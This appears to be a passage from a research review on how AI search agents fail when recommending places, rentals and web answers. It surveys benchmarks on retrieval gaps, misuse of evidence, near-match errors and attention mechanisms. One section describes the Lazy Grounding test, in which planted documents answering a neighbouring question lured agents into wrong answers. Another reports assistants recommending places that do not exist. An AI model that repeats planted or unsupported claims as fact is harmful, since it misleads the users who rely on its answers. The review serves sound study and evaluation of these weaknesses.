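| Chaoyang, Beijing | 343,916 | 2.17 | 62.9% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| Huangpu, Shanghai | 79,058 | 3.09 | 41.4% | 63.7% | 68.6% |
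| Dabancheng, Urumqi | 2,270 | 2.37 | 68.7% | 80.8% | 81.2% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents did worse in Huangpu both because its places are densely packed and because its requests are more complex. Requests there contain about one more constraint on average, which gives a recommendation one more way to fail. The number of places alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Chaoyang has more than four times as many places as Huangpu and agents did much better there.

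The number of constraints is probably not the whole explanation, because agents also met a smaller share of the individual constraints in Huangpu (68.8%, compared with 77.1% in Chaoyang). The constraints may be harder to meet there. Separating these causes would require giving agents matching requests in all three districts. The type of constraint also makes a difference. Agents succeeded on 72.8% of satisfiable requests with a hard factual constraint, but on only 60.4% of those with a hard constraint that depended on reviews.

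Agents had few places to sort through in Dabancheng, but they were worse at recognizing impossible requests there than in Chaoyang. They refused 87.5% of these requests in Chaoyang and 75.6% in Dabancheng, where the average agent answered about one in four with a place that could not be right. Zhang and colleagues think agents with few candidates may settle for an unsuitable one so that they have something to offer.

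These requests are impossible because their constraints conflict, so an agent may spot the problem before it searches. With the $800 budget in Springfield, by contrast, the agent has to check every record to find out that no rental qualifies. The refusal rates in *ATLAS-Bench* may therefore be higher than agents would achieve on ordinary searches that have no match.

### More results and more searching

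An agent that sees more records is more likely to find the right one, but it also has more information to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this with one model, Qwen3.8-27B with thinking turned off. When each search returned 30 places instead of 20, Success@k rose from 77.9% to 82.6%, but factual accuracy fell from 76% to 72% and CSR fell from 60.4% to 56.4%.

The differences are small, though. The spacing of the scores is consistent with a sample of 100 requests, 86 of them satisfiable. If that is the sample, the increase in Success@k and the fall in factual accuracy each amount to four requests. When the search system drew from a larger pool of candidates, going from 20 to 30 places had the opposite effect, lowering Success@k and raising factual accuracy.

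*LocalSearchBench* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test. It comes mostly from researchers at Meituan, a Chinese platform for restaurants, hotels and other local services, and has 900 questions and a database of 1.35 million businesses in nine cities. Each question requires several linked searches, such as finding a restaurant and then something to do nearby. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, answered 35.6% correctly. When its searches returned 30 businesses instead of 20, from a proportionally larger pool, correctness fell by 3.7% and faithfulness by 4.3%. He, Tian and colleagues attribute these drops to information overload.

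They also varied how many rounds of searching DeepSeek-V3.2 could do. A model judge scored the faithfulness of the answers.

| Permitted rounds | Average tool calls | Correct | Complete | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.46 | 30.6% | 70.6% | 54.7% |
| 3 | 2.78 | 33.6% | 74.8% | 43.5% |
| 5 | 3.21 | 35.6% | 77.6% | 39.8% |
| 8 | 4.02 | 32.4% | 73.2% | 37.4% |

Correctness peaked at five rounds, but faithfulness fell throughout. He and colleagues argue that extra rounds bring in noise. That fits the results after five rounds, when answers became less correct, less complete and slightly less faithful.

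This explanation fits the start of the decline less well. Almost two-thirds of the fall in faithfulness came between two rounds and three, when the agent made only about 0.3 more tool calls on average. Its answers also covered more of what the user had asked in that step, and a fuller answer makes more claims that the records may not support. A fixed procedure with a single search is an extreme case of the same pattern. It had the highest faithfulness of any system with database access, 66.1%, but got only 15.2% of the questions right.

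Adding web search to the business database had a similar effect. For three of the stronger models, it raised correctness by 8.9 points on average and lowered faithfulness by 2.8.

The fall from 54.7% to about 37% is not a general rule. In the smaller test by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B had a factual accuracy of 79% with two rounds and 76% with eight, and the scores in between rose and fell without a trend. The two benchmarks use different models, requests and judges. Extra searching may also do more harm on linked questions, because an early mistake affects everything that follows.

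Zhang and colleagues also tested one long request, for a couple's day out in Chaoyang, in two ways. When Qwen3.8-Max planned the whole day at once, its CSR was 77.8%. When it handled seven stages as separate requests, the plan was richer and more practical, but CSR fell to 57.8% and the answer failed the factual check. This is a single case, but it is consistent with the other results, in which more detailed answers helped the user but contained more errors.

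### Weak search or invention?

In *LifePlanner*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that models fail less because they invent information than because they explore poorly. They built a map of about 10 square kilometres with more than 3,600 places and some 200,000 social-media posts and comments, then gave ten models 667 tasks. The easiest tasks need a single lookup, the middle level needs several lookups and some calculation, and the hardest require a choice under additional constraints, such as the best order for visiting several shops before they close.

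| Average over ten models | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 89.4% | 57.7% | 40.2% |
| Needed evidence found | 96.5% | 80.4% | 64.6% |
| Faithfulness to the database | 96.7% | 89.4% | 86.4% |
| Answers that met every stated attribute | 96.1% | 86.9% | 80.8% |

On the hardest tasks, the agents found less than two-thirds of the evidence they needed, but their reasoning stayed fairly faithful to what they found. Dong and colleagues describe agents that kept searching with the wrong tag until they ran out of tool calls, and others that stopped before they had enough information.

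The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the pass rate is all or nothing while the faithfulness figure is an average of scores from three model judges. The 86.4% therefore does not mean that 86.4% of runs were free of distortion, and faithful reasoning does not guarantee a suitable answer. The last row of the table shows more directly how often answers break the request. An answer passes only if the places in it have every attribute the user explicitly asked for, such as being open at a certain hour. By that measure, 4% of answers failed on the easiest tasks and 19% on the hardest.

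Dong and colleagues list weak integration of constraints as another main cause. In one of their cases, a model planned the shortest route between several shops without factoring in when each would close, an error that better searching would not have prevented.

Two of the other benchmark papers also sorted failures by cause. Zhang and colleagues assigned each of 1,826 failures to one category. They attributed 33.7% to misunderstanding the request, 26.2% to using tools badly, 22.6% to poor grounding in the evidence and 17.5% to failing to adapt the search. Among weaker models, bad tool use was the largest category, at 35.3%. In *LocalSearchBench*, three experts examined 580 failures by DeepSeek-V3.2. They attributed 38.6% to erratic tool use, 30.9% to a lack of planning, 18.8% to long, noisy search results and 11.7% to queries that left out important constraints.

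Both analyses attribute roughly a fifth of failures to the handling of retrieved text. That probably underestimates grounding failures as a whole, because an agent that misunderstands a hard constraint will choose the wrong record from a good list, and Zhang and colleagues could count that as misunderstanding the request. These figures are also shares of failures, so they don't measure how often agents fail. Separating faults in the search from faults in the use of evidence requires tests designed for that purpose.

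### What is known from deployed services

The error rates from the Amap and Meituan benchmarks do not measure how often the companies' public assistants make mistakes. The benchmarks draw on real searches and business data, but the researchers tested general-purpose models on frozen copies of that data. The public assistants may use other models, extra filters or human-written rules.

Evidence from travellers themselves is weaker. The Texas television station KVIA published a report on a survey by Greetwell, a travel concierge company. According to KVIA's *Survey* (2026), 55% of travellers who had used AI for a trip had received at least one bad recommendation. They could choose more than one type of problem:

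| Problem | Share of travellers who used AI |
|---|---|
| Wrong prices, opening hours or other details | 27% |
| Fully booked or unavailable | 21% |
| Wrong for what they had asked | 17% |
| Place, tour or activity did not exist | 16% |
| Business had closed permanently | 10% |

Greetwell has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of AI travel planning, and the answers depend on what people noticed and remember. The 17% also cannot be compared with the error rates in *ATLAS-Bench* or *LifePlanner*, because Greetwell's figures count travellers rather than recommendations. Someone who got one bad suggestion out of 50 counts the same as someone who got only bad ones.

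The survey also does not distinguish between an assistant that searched current listings and a chatbot that answered from memory. Either could have recommended a tour that does not exist. An assistant may recommend a permanently closed restaurant only because its database is out of date. To measure grounding failures in a live service, an auditor would need to send it a fixed set of requests, save the listings it retrieves each time, and compare them with its answers.

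## Is the fault in the search or in the use of what was found?

Suppose the agent in Springfield recommends A and never mentions E. The search may have missed E. Or it may have listed E's title, but the agent never opened the page with the price and the fee. Or the agent may have opened that page and miscalculated the cost. The user gets the same incomplete answer in all three cases, but a developer would have to fix a different problem in each.

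### Tracing a wrong answer to a stage

A person can find the fault by reading the log of the run. *SearchAuditor* (2026) instructs annotators to start from the wrong answer, work backwards through the claims, sources and decisions behind it, and then read forwards to find the first step that did harm. They may not look anything up or use the correct answer to justify the diagnosis, which limits hindsight bias.

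This is slow, but a program can do a rougher version if people have already marked which documents contain the answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark with 830 questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents, has such labels. Each question describes its answer through indirect clues. One asks for the official bird of a US state, and identifies the state by its population growth, the year its governor married and the country it borders. On average, 6.1 documents are relevant to a question, and about half of those, the *gold* documents, are enough to derive the answer.

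### The two gaps in six open-weight agents

Qi Liu and three colleagues used these labels in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*. They gave six models with downloadable weights the same two tools. One searched the collection and returned five documents, each with a snippet of up to 512 tokens (a few hundred words). The other opened a document in full. Because all six agents used the same search system, differences in what they found came from the queries they wrote.

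Let G be the gold documents for a question and S the documents that appeared in any of the agent's search results. If the agent fails to give the right answer, the run has

a retrieval gap if G ∩ S = ∅

a utilization gap if G ∩ S ≠ ∅

A gold document counts as found even if the agent never opened it. This makes some sense because snippets made up 66 to 85% of the text in the agents' context windows, while opened documents made up only 2 to 16%.

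Retrieval gaps accounted for 51.6 to 64.1% of the errors of five agents. Kimi K2.6 was the exception, with utilization gaps making up 52.0% of its errors. Both faults were therefore common in every agent. Accuracy did not predict which fault was more common, since Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had different main faults but answered 69.2% and 68.6% of questions correctly.

Runs that ended without an answer have a large effect on these figures. Kimi K2.6 gave no answer in 16.5% of its runs, and Tongyi DeepResearch gave none in 38.0%, mostly because its context window overflowed. If only finished runs count, retrieval gaps fall from 48.0% to 24.4% of Kimi's errors and from 56.9% to 39.0% of Tongyi's. So when either agent gave a wrong answer, it had usually seen at least one document that contained the right answer.

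Agents still rarely answered correctly without finding the evidence. On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document and others did not. The agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

The labels show where the evidence was lost but not why. On the question about the state bird, GLM 5.1 took a clue about a neighbouring country to mean that the answer could lie outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India and answered "Himalayan Monal", but the correct answer was Idaho's Mountain Bluebird. If the agent's searches returned no gold document, the program would label this a retrieval gap, even though the original mistake was misreading the question.

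"Found" is also a loose term here, because retrieving one gold document is enough to count. In 43.2% of gpt-oss-120b's utilization gaps, the agent had retrieved only some of the gold documents. Kimi K2.6 had retrieved all of them in 71.4% of its utilization gaps, so there is a stronger case that it misused its evidence.

### Documents that the search returns and the model never sees

In *Question's Gambit*, Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion on the same 830 questions. Their system splits each question into clues, about ten on average, and searches for each one. It then ranks the pooled results by how well they match the whole question and gives the agent the top five documents. The agent then continues searching as usual. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, this opening step raised accuracy from 83.1% to 90.5%.

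Hamidi Rad and colleagues sorted the remaining 79 wrong answers by how far any gold document had progressed. The last column below shows how the same cases are classified under Liu and colleagues' definitions.

| Furthest point that a gold document reached | Wrong answers | By Liu's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| No search returned one | 3 | Retrieval gap |
| A search returned one, but the agent never saw a snippet or preview of it | 44 | Retrieval gap |
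| The agent saw a preview, but did not open or cite the document | 9 | Utilization gap |
| The agent opened or cited one and still answered wrongly | 23 | Utilization gap |

In 53 cases, the search returned the evidence, but the agent did not open the document that contained it. Hamidi Rad and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem is mainly how the agent selects and uses evidence, because the search almost always returns it.

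Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "retrieved". *Question's Gambit* counts a document as retrieved once a search has returned it, even if it ranks too low for the agent to look at it. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a search returned only five documents and the agent saw a snippet of each. If a document counted only when the agent saw at least a snippet of it, the agent in *Question's Gambit* would have failed to retrieve the evidence in the 44 cases on the second row. Retrieval gaps would then account for 47 of its 79 errors, or 59%, well within the range that Liu and colleagues report for five of their six agents.

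Whether to blame the search or the agent for those 44 cases is partly a matter of choice, because the agent could have looked further down the list or the search system could have ranked the document higher. The opening step ranked some documents higher, and with it the average share of gold documents that the agent saw at least in preview rose from 72.9% to 85.9%.

Other differences between the two experiments may matter too. GPT-5.5 got far fewer questions wrong than any of the six open-weight agents, and a stronger agent may make different kinds of errors. Hamidi Rad and colleagues also used BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, while Liu and colleagues used a neural model that compares meanings. Neither team changed these factors one at a time, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

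The definition of recall can change the measured figure substantially. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) points out that *BrowseComp-Plus* repeats each answer in several documents. In the paper's own test on the benchmark, recall was 44% when the system had to retrieve every copy of the answer and 80% when any copy would do. The share of correct answers was 79% under both definitions.

Liu and colleagues saw a shift of this kind when they repeated their experiment on the open web with four agents and 200 questions. Retrieval gaps rose to between 68% and 88% of errors. There were no human labels, so a model judged whether the facts an agent had gathered were together enough to answer the question. This test was stricter because a single good document no longer counted as success, which may explain the rise. But the open web may also be harder to search than a fixed collection, and the experiment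 cannot separate the two explanations.

### Agents that answer without opening anything

In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) looked more closely at agents that answer without properly reading the search results they receive. They collected 12,000 runs by two inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia-style passages. Each search returned five short snippets, and the agent had to make another call to read a full passage.

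Of the 3,807 wrong answers, 46.5% showed only a failure to inspect the evidence: the agent opened nothing, took its answer from a snippet alone, or read passages that mentioned fewer than 80% of the names in the question. Another 21.4% showed only a failure after the agent had read a relevant passage. The 21.4% figure is probably too low, because one of the three question sets lacks the labels needed to detect such failures.

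Roh and Han then tested whether skipping the reading had caused the errors. They reran the questions that GPT-5-mini had answered without opening anything, this time rejecting any answer until the agent had read at least one passage. Accuracy rose by 14.9 to 19.9 points, depending on the question set. In the two sets with full labels, 94% of the forced reads opened a relevant passage, so the agent could usually have reached the evidence with one more call.

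The benefit depended on how carefully the agent already worked. When GPT-5-mini was set to reason more before each step, it skipped less reading even without the rule, and adding the rule brought no improvement. On one set of 100 questions, accuracy fell by seven points because the forced reads used up the agent's limited number of steps. The finding is best taken as a warning about cheap agents that reason little before each step.

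### The balance depends on the question

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, ran the same agent on three sets of questions and sorted its errors into three groups. In a retrieval failure, no gold page appeared in the results. In a selection failure, one appeared but the agent did not open it. In a synthesis failure, the agent opened a gold page and still answered wrongly.

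On a version of *BrowseComp-Plus*, retrieval failures were the largest group and affected 42.7 to 46.5% of all questions. On two sets of Wikipedia questions, the agent retrieved a gold page about 95% of the time, and synthesis failures affected 48.2 to 60.1% of questions. The agent and its tools were the same throughout, so the balance between retrieval and synthesis failures on one set of questions is a poor guide to the balance on another. The synthesis figures are somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues required an exact match with the answer key and so counted correct answers in different words as failures.

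They also traced five wrong answers from the *BrowseComp-Plus* set by hand, to check that the automatic labels made sense:

- In three runs, no gold page ever appeared in the results. The agent answered "Santiago" instead of "Boston", named the wrong person, and in the third case gave the year 1845 when the answer was a person's name.
- In one run, the correct answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid mosque. The results included three of the four gold pages, but the agent twice opened a list of the world's largest mosques instead, and answered "Faisal Mosque".
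- In one run, the agent opened a section that contained the correct answer, "Red", and then answered "white".

Five cases are too few to show how common each fault is, but all three occurred in the same agent on the same kind of question.

A study of chemistry questions found that misuse of the retrieved text played a much larger role. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) had 11 models answer questions that need up to four linked facts, with up to five rounds of search. They call a wrong answer a composition failure if the correct substance or claim appeared somewhere in the retrieved text. The model may have picked another substance from the same text, been too vague, or merged two substances into one. On average, 87.3% of wrong answers were composition failures.

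The definition sets a low bar for the search. Each round returned ten passages, so a long run could produce 50, and the right name might appear in one of them without the facts needed to recognize it. When Astaraki and colleagues counted only runs that had retrieved evidence for every link in the chain, the figure fell to 58.6%, still a majority. Missing evidence also mattered, because accuracy was 77.9% when the search had covered every link and 49.2% when it had missed at least one.

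### Giving the model the right documents

Another way to separate the two faults is to remove the search. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the relevant documents for each question and no tools. It answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, and 87.4% when it received only the gold documents, so the extra documents did not noticeably lower its accuracy. The six agents had averaged 59.5% when they searched for themselves. Poor searching does not explain the whole 28-point difference, because GPT-4o also read the documents and answered the questions in place of the agents.

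The 87.5% figure is not a fixed ceiling either. In the same kind of test in *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-4.1 scored 93.5%. The smaller Qwen3-32B scored 83.3%, partly because the documents for 50 questions did not fit in its context window. People checked the questions that GPT-4.1 missed and confirmed that the documents contained the answers. GPT-4.1 scored only 14.6% when it had to search with BM25. In *Question's Gambit*, GPT-5.5 reached 90.5% with documents that its system had to find.

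The chemistry study gives another reason for caution. Its models averaged 69.1% when they received exactly the right passages at the start and 80.9% when they searched in stages. Astaraki and colleagues argue that alternating between retrieval and reasoning keeps the model focused on a few useful passages at a time. That may be part of the reason, but the models also wrote different amounts in the two conditions. Given the right passages, GPT-4o replied with about ten tokens and scored 56.3%. When the researchers told it to reason step by step over the same passages, it scored 78.1%, close to the 82.0% it reached by searching. Most of its apparent inability to use the evidence came from answering without reasoning through the passages first.

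*DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, applies this method in finer steps. It gives models the right pages, then also descriptions of where to look on them, and finally the individual facts. The results suggest that extracting the facts is the main difficulty, more than finding the page.

Some wrong answers may differ from the key only in format, which would make them failures of neither search nor use. Liu and colleagues compared each wrong answer with the key, character by character. Based on similarity, they attributed 19.9% of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers to punctuation, capitals or extra wording, along with 18.6% of GLM 5.1's and 17.7% of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's. They suggest that tidying the text would recover roughly this share of errors, which is probably too optimistic. They count any answer at least 60% similar to the key, and "1845" and "1846" are 75% similar by a standard measure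 of this kind, so a wrong year could be counted as a formatting difference. The grader was also a language model, which should have accepted an answer that differed only in its capitals.

### From single answers to lists of records

These experiments use web pages and documents, and nearly all the questions have one short answer. A search for rentals returns many similar records, several of which may be correct, so a single label for the whole answer does not work there.

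Let D* be all the records in the database that meet the request, whether or not the search returned them. R is still the set of returned records and Â the set that the agent reports. The missing items then fall into two groups:

lost in the search = D* \ R

lost in use = (D* ∩ R) \ Â

Suppose a seventh rental, G, also qualifies, but the tool returns only the first six. If the agent reports only A, it misses G because the search didn't return it, but leaving out E is an error in use because the search did return E. Under the rule used by Liu and colleagues, the whole answer would count as a utilization gap, because the search returned at least one correct record. If the agent also offers D, that is another error in use, since D's record shows that it costs too much. A list that stops early also makes counts and totals unreliable.

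The proportions could shift in either direction. Listing tools often return prices and dates directly, so there may be no page for the agent to neglect. But the agent has to check every record against every constraint, and the records resemble each other far more than web pages usually do, so it has more chances to misuse what it has found.

The closest evidence comes from *SGR-Bench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which has 100 tasks on public data sites, such as environmental and regulatory databases. The agent has to set the right filters before the relevant records appear, then return complete, structured results. Li and colleagues examined 156 failed runs and attributed 37.2% to drifting outside the right scope, 27.6% to applying the wrong criterion, and only 10.3% to composing the final answer. The agents often reached a relevant site but set it up wrongly.

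On those sites, if the model misunderstands a condition, it sets the wrong filter and the right records never appear. If a rental tool returned everything in Springfield, the model would have to do the filtering itself, and the same misunderstanding would be a fault in how it used the records. Misunderstood requests, the largest group of failures that Zhang and colleagues found in *ATLAS-Bench*, can therefore be faults in either the search or the use of its results.

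## Why do agents accept a record that almost fits the request?

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), which compares ways of connecting shopping agents to websites, found that agents tended to accept products that met most requirements but differed in one key attribute. The largest class of errors, about 25%, was products that failed a requirement, often a specific one such as memory size. In one case, the agent returned a kit of memory sticks instead of a single stick with the same capacity. In *ShopSimulator* (2026), Claude-4-Sonnet also tended to ignore important attributes and enforce constraints weakly when choosing products.

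A near match is a true record or fact that fits a slightly different request. In the Springfield example, rentals B, C, D and F are near matches because each fails exactly one condition. Some benchmark designers create near matches on purpose. The instructions for building *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of personal assistants, call for at least five items per requirement that fail only that requirement and otherwise look almost identical to the correct item.

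Real data also contains many near matches. Of the 3,200 US place names in the database behind *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026), 1,779 (55.6%) belong to more than one place in the country. *Who Gets Named* (2026) found that models answering questions about European cities cited the websites of 44 local businesses in American towns with the same names, including car dealers in Warsaw, Indiana, and Dublin, Ohio.

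### What filtering requires

To filter records by reading them, a model has to keep every condition available while it works through the list. It has to connect each value with the right record, which researchers call binding. It also has to test each record against each condition and combine the results so that failing any one condition excludes the record.

A fault in any of these steps could put B in the answer. The model may fail to retain the condition "Illinois", attach another record's state to B, skip the test, or accept a match on three of the four conditions. To tell these faults apart, researchers have to examine the calculations inside the model, so they mostly use models with downloadable weights.

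### Attention heads that hold a condition

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, a long list of numbers that successive layers update. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For the current token, a head computes a query vector q, and for each earlier token i it computes a key vector kᵢ. The weight that the head gives to token i is

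wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The better a token's key matches the query, the more information the head takes from that token.

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found attention heads whose query vectors represent a condition such as "is a fruit". They gave Llama-70B short lists, such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", followed by a request to find the fruit. Just before the model answered, these "filter heads" put most of their attention on "Peach".

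That pattern could be a by-product of the model's answer, so the researchers tested whether the heads helped to cause it:

1. They ran the model on a prompt that asked for a fruit and saved the query vectors of the chosen heads.
2. They took a second prompt, with a different list and a request for a vehicle.
3. They ran the model on this second prompt, but replaced the heads' query vectors with the saved ones.
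4. They checked whether the model now chose the fruit in the second list.

With 79 heads, it did so in 86.3% of trials. The method still worked in 80% of trials when the original list contained no fruit, so the vectors must carry the condition and not just a particular answer. The researchers also stopped the 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the model's total, from reading the list. Accuracy on trials the model had previously answered correctly fell from 100% to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they did the same to 79 random heads.

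Heads chosen for their role in sorting objects also worked for some other conditions:

| Condition | Trials in which the moved condition took effect |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| A person's profession | 83.6% |
| The country a landmark is in | 57.6% |
| A person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Whether a word rhymes with another | 4.1% |

When the prompt told the model to recall the nationalities or countries first, those two rates rose by about ten points. Filter heads apparently work better when the relevant property is already part of the item's representation. Rental records state their location and price, which should help filter heads select the right ones.

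The heads did not show their usual pattern on tasks about letters, alphabetical order or sound. They also played little part in two of the study's six tasks, counting the matching items and checking whether any existed. Blocking the heads identified for those tasks left accuracy at 89.8% and 98.6%, respectively.

Gemma-27B and two smaller models, Llama-8B and Gemma-9B, also had filter heads. But the lists were much simpler than search results. Each item was a single name with no separate fields, and the test of list length used at most seven non-matching items.

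### Flags set while reading

An agent usually receives the user's request before any records. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the question before the list, moving the query vectors had almost no effect, although the model still answered about 99% of questions correctly. Because the condition came first, the model could filter another way, by testing each item as it processed it and storing the result as a flag in the item's representation.

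To check this, the researchers replaced the items' representations with ones from other prompts, so that only one wrong item carried a flag. When they also changed the prompt's last two tokens, the model consistently chose the wrong item. Removing the flags from all the items cut accuracy to 46.1%, but left it at 96.1% when the question came after the list.

Flags therefore probably explain how an agent reads search results better than filter heads do. But the two mechanisms can operate together, and an agent that restates the request after reading the records might rely on filter heads again.

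These models process text left to right, so a flag can reflect only a condition the model has already read. If the Springfield user adds "it has to be in Illinois" after the listings arrive, the model's representations of them cannot contain a flag for that condition. The model would have to apply the condition afterwards, through filter heads or some other means. The study did not test follow-up requests like this.

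### When three conditions out of four look good enough

Attention scores add up, whereas the correct test for a rental multiplies its conditions. Sen Sharma and colleagues added the query vectors for two conditions, such as "is a fruit" and "is a vehicle", and put the sum into the model. In 65.2% of trials, the model chose the item that met *either* condition. The formula for the weights helps to explain why:

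(q₁ + q₂) · k = q₁ · k + q₂ · k

An item that satisfies one condition still gets a higher score, even if it fails the other.

Suppose a head combined the four Springfield conditions this way, with each satisfied condition adding s to a record's score. Rentals A and E would score 4s, and the four near matches would score 3s. Each near match would then get e⁻ˢ times the weight of a full match. Together, the near matches would receive 42% of the weight if s = 1, but only 1.3% if s = 5. How well adding the conditions works therefore depends on how strongly the head responds to each one.

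This calculation shows how partial credit could arise, but there is no evidence that agents filter rentals this way. The researchers added the vectors themselves, whereas a model that reads "in Illinois and with two bedrooms" may form a query vector that correctly requires both conditions.

*MultiConIR* (2025) tested 13 models that retrieve or rank documents and found that they became worse at separating true matches from near misses as queries included more conditions. Such models often determine which records an agent sees, but they score text for relevance and do not write the agent's answer.

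The main limitation of the filter-head experiments is that they scored only examples the model could already answer correctly. They help explain how models filter successfully, but no experiment in the study showed a weak filter head or a wrong flag causing an agent to accept a near match. The link between this mechanism and agents' errors is therefore an inference.

### Attaching a value to the right record

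A model can also check the right condition against a value from the wrong record. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied descriptions such as "a green square and a blue circle". They found that models track which colour belongs to which object by adding matching vectors, called binding IDs, to the representations of the object and its colour.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on longer lists of up to 20 statements such as "Ann loves pie". To answer a question like "Who loves pie?", the models combined three signals: the position of the statement in the list, the word used in the question, and a direct pointer to the answer. To separate the signals, the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from another prompt, designed so that each signal pointed to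 a different item.

In a 20-item list, position almost completely determined the model's answer at the start and end, but accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle. The position signal for middle items weakened as the list grew from 3 to 20 statements. Answers that none of the signals explained tended to come from statements near the indicated position.

In an ordinary prompt, the signals point to the same item. A small Gemma model consistently gave the right answer when position agreed with one of the other signals. The study therefore identifies a weakness but doesn't show how often it causes mistakes.

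This system may work less well on rental listings. Every name and attribute in the experimental lists was different, but five of the six Springfield rentals are in Illinois and five have two bedrooms. Neither "Illinois" nor "two bedrooms" identifies a single record, so the model may have to rely more on position. This is a guess, because the experiments did not include rental listings.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) examined what happens inside a model when binding fails in *Legible Failures*. They gave 16 open models eight made-up pairs of nouns and action words, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one of the nouns. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct pairing from the model's internal vectors.

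When a model answered wrongly, the probe still found the right action word about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight words. So the model sometimes had the correct binding but did not use it, much like a utilization gap on a smaller scale. In a related test on eight models, pushing the vectors toward the probe's answer raised accuracy by an average of 16.8 points, which is evidence that the information could affect the output. This intervention also made between 3% and 36% of correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

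All 16 models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen2.5-14B, got 97.9% of the questions right, so a current commercial model is unlikely to make many errors with eight simple pairs, though it might with longer or more repetitive lists. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models had to report the latest value for a label whose value kept changing, and accuracy fell steadily as the number of older values grew. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found a similar effect in all 39 models it tested. When old values interfered, the models tended to return one of the earliest and very rarely invented a value. More than 97% of incorrect retrievals showed no sign of uncertainty.

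### Wrong targets in office tasks

Similar records confuse agents only some of the time. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as sending an email to "Alex" or rescheduling a meeting. The models always picked the right tool, but under four ordinary methods they applied it to the wrong person, document or event in 24 to 26% of runs.

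| What made the task difficult | Runs with the wrong target |
|---|---|
| Near-duplicate records | 0% |
| Several versions of a document | 0% |
| Several people or things with the same name | 20% |
| The right target depended on time | 90–100% |
| The request did not identify one target | 92–100% |

These results suggest that resemblance alone is not enough to cause errors, and that conditions involving time deserve particular attention. But the percentages for time are consistent with only eight tasks, each run on five models, and the usual mistake was choosing an internal meeting about a launch instead of the intended launch event. The high error rate for time may therefore come from one situation that the models handled badly.

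The result in the last row is partly due to the test's design. The ordinary methods required the agent to act, and any action on an ambiguous request counted as wrong. Two stricter methods let the agent ask a question or hold off when it was unsure. With these methods, agents never acted on the wrong target, but they completed only 26.0% and 31.7% of the tasks, down from about 75%.

### True answers to a neighbouring question

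*Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested near matches in web search directly. For each question, a language model wrote a neighbouring question with one requirement changed and a different answer. For example, one original question asked how many academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024, and the answer was 123. The neighbouring question asked about 2023, when the number was 108.

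The researchers then created ten documents that gave the neighbouring answer and added them to the pool of search results. The search tool ranked the pool by similarity to the agent's query and returned the top ten. The added documents included the neighbouring question or a paraphrase of it, so an agent could have noticed that they answered a different question.

Three agents each tried 100 questions from four benchmarks, three times with the documents and three times without. Across the 12 pairs of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by at most 17.3. The largest drop was on XBench, a set of web-search questions:

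| Model | Correct without the documents | Correct with them | Gave the neighbouring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 69.3% | 52.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.0% | 52.7% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 71.0% | 7.7% |

The fall in accuracy was statistically clear in six of the 12 pairs, all with Tongyi DeepResearch or GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose on one benchmark, from 43.0% to 52.3%. In one question from that benchmark, the added documents named a video game, but the user wanted its main character. The agent used the title as a clue and found the character.

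The share of neighbouring answers is better evidence that agents misused documents than the fall in accuracy is. The tool returned only ten results, so the added documents could push useful pages off the list, and some errors may have occurred because agents never saw those pages. Agents gave the neighbouring answer at least some of the time in all 12 pairs.

Gemini 3 Flash may have done better partly because it rarely opened the added pages. In a sample of 100 XBench questions, snippets from these pages appeared in every run, but Gemini opened a page in only two runs, while Tongyi DeepResearch did so in 74. Tongyi was also more likely to adopt a neighbouring answer on questions it had got wrong without the added pages (41.3%) than on those it had got right (20.7%). An agent seems more likely to accept a neighbouring answer when it has not found a good one.

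These rates do not measure how often ordinary searches mislead agents, because the researchers planted ten documents that all gave the same answer. When the ten documents supported several different neighbouring answers, Tongyi adopted one of them in 15.0% of runs instead of 20.2%, and its accuracy was 73.0% instead of 49.5%. A single Missouri rental among six records might therefore be less likely to mislead an agent. Some of the documents may also have been false, since reviewers who manually checked 40 neighbouring questions confirmed that the answer was true for 34.

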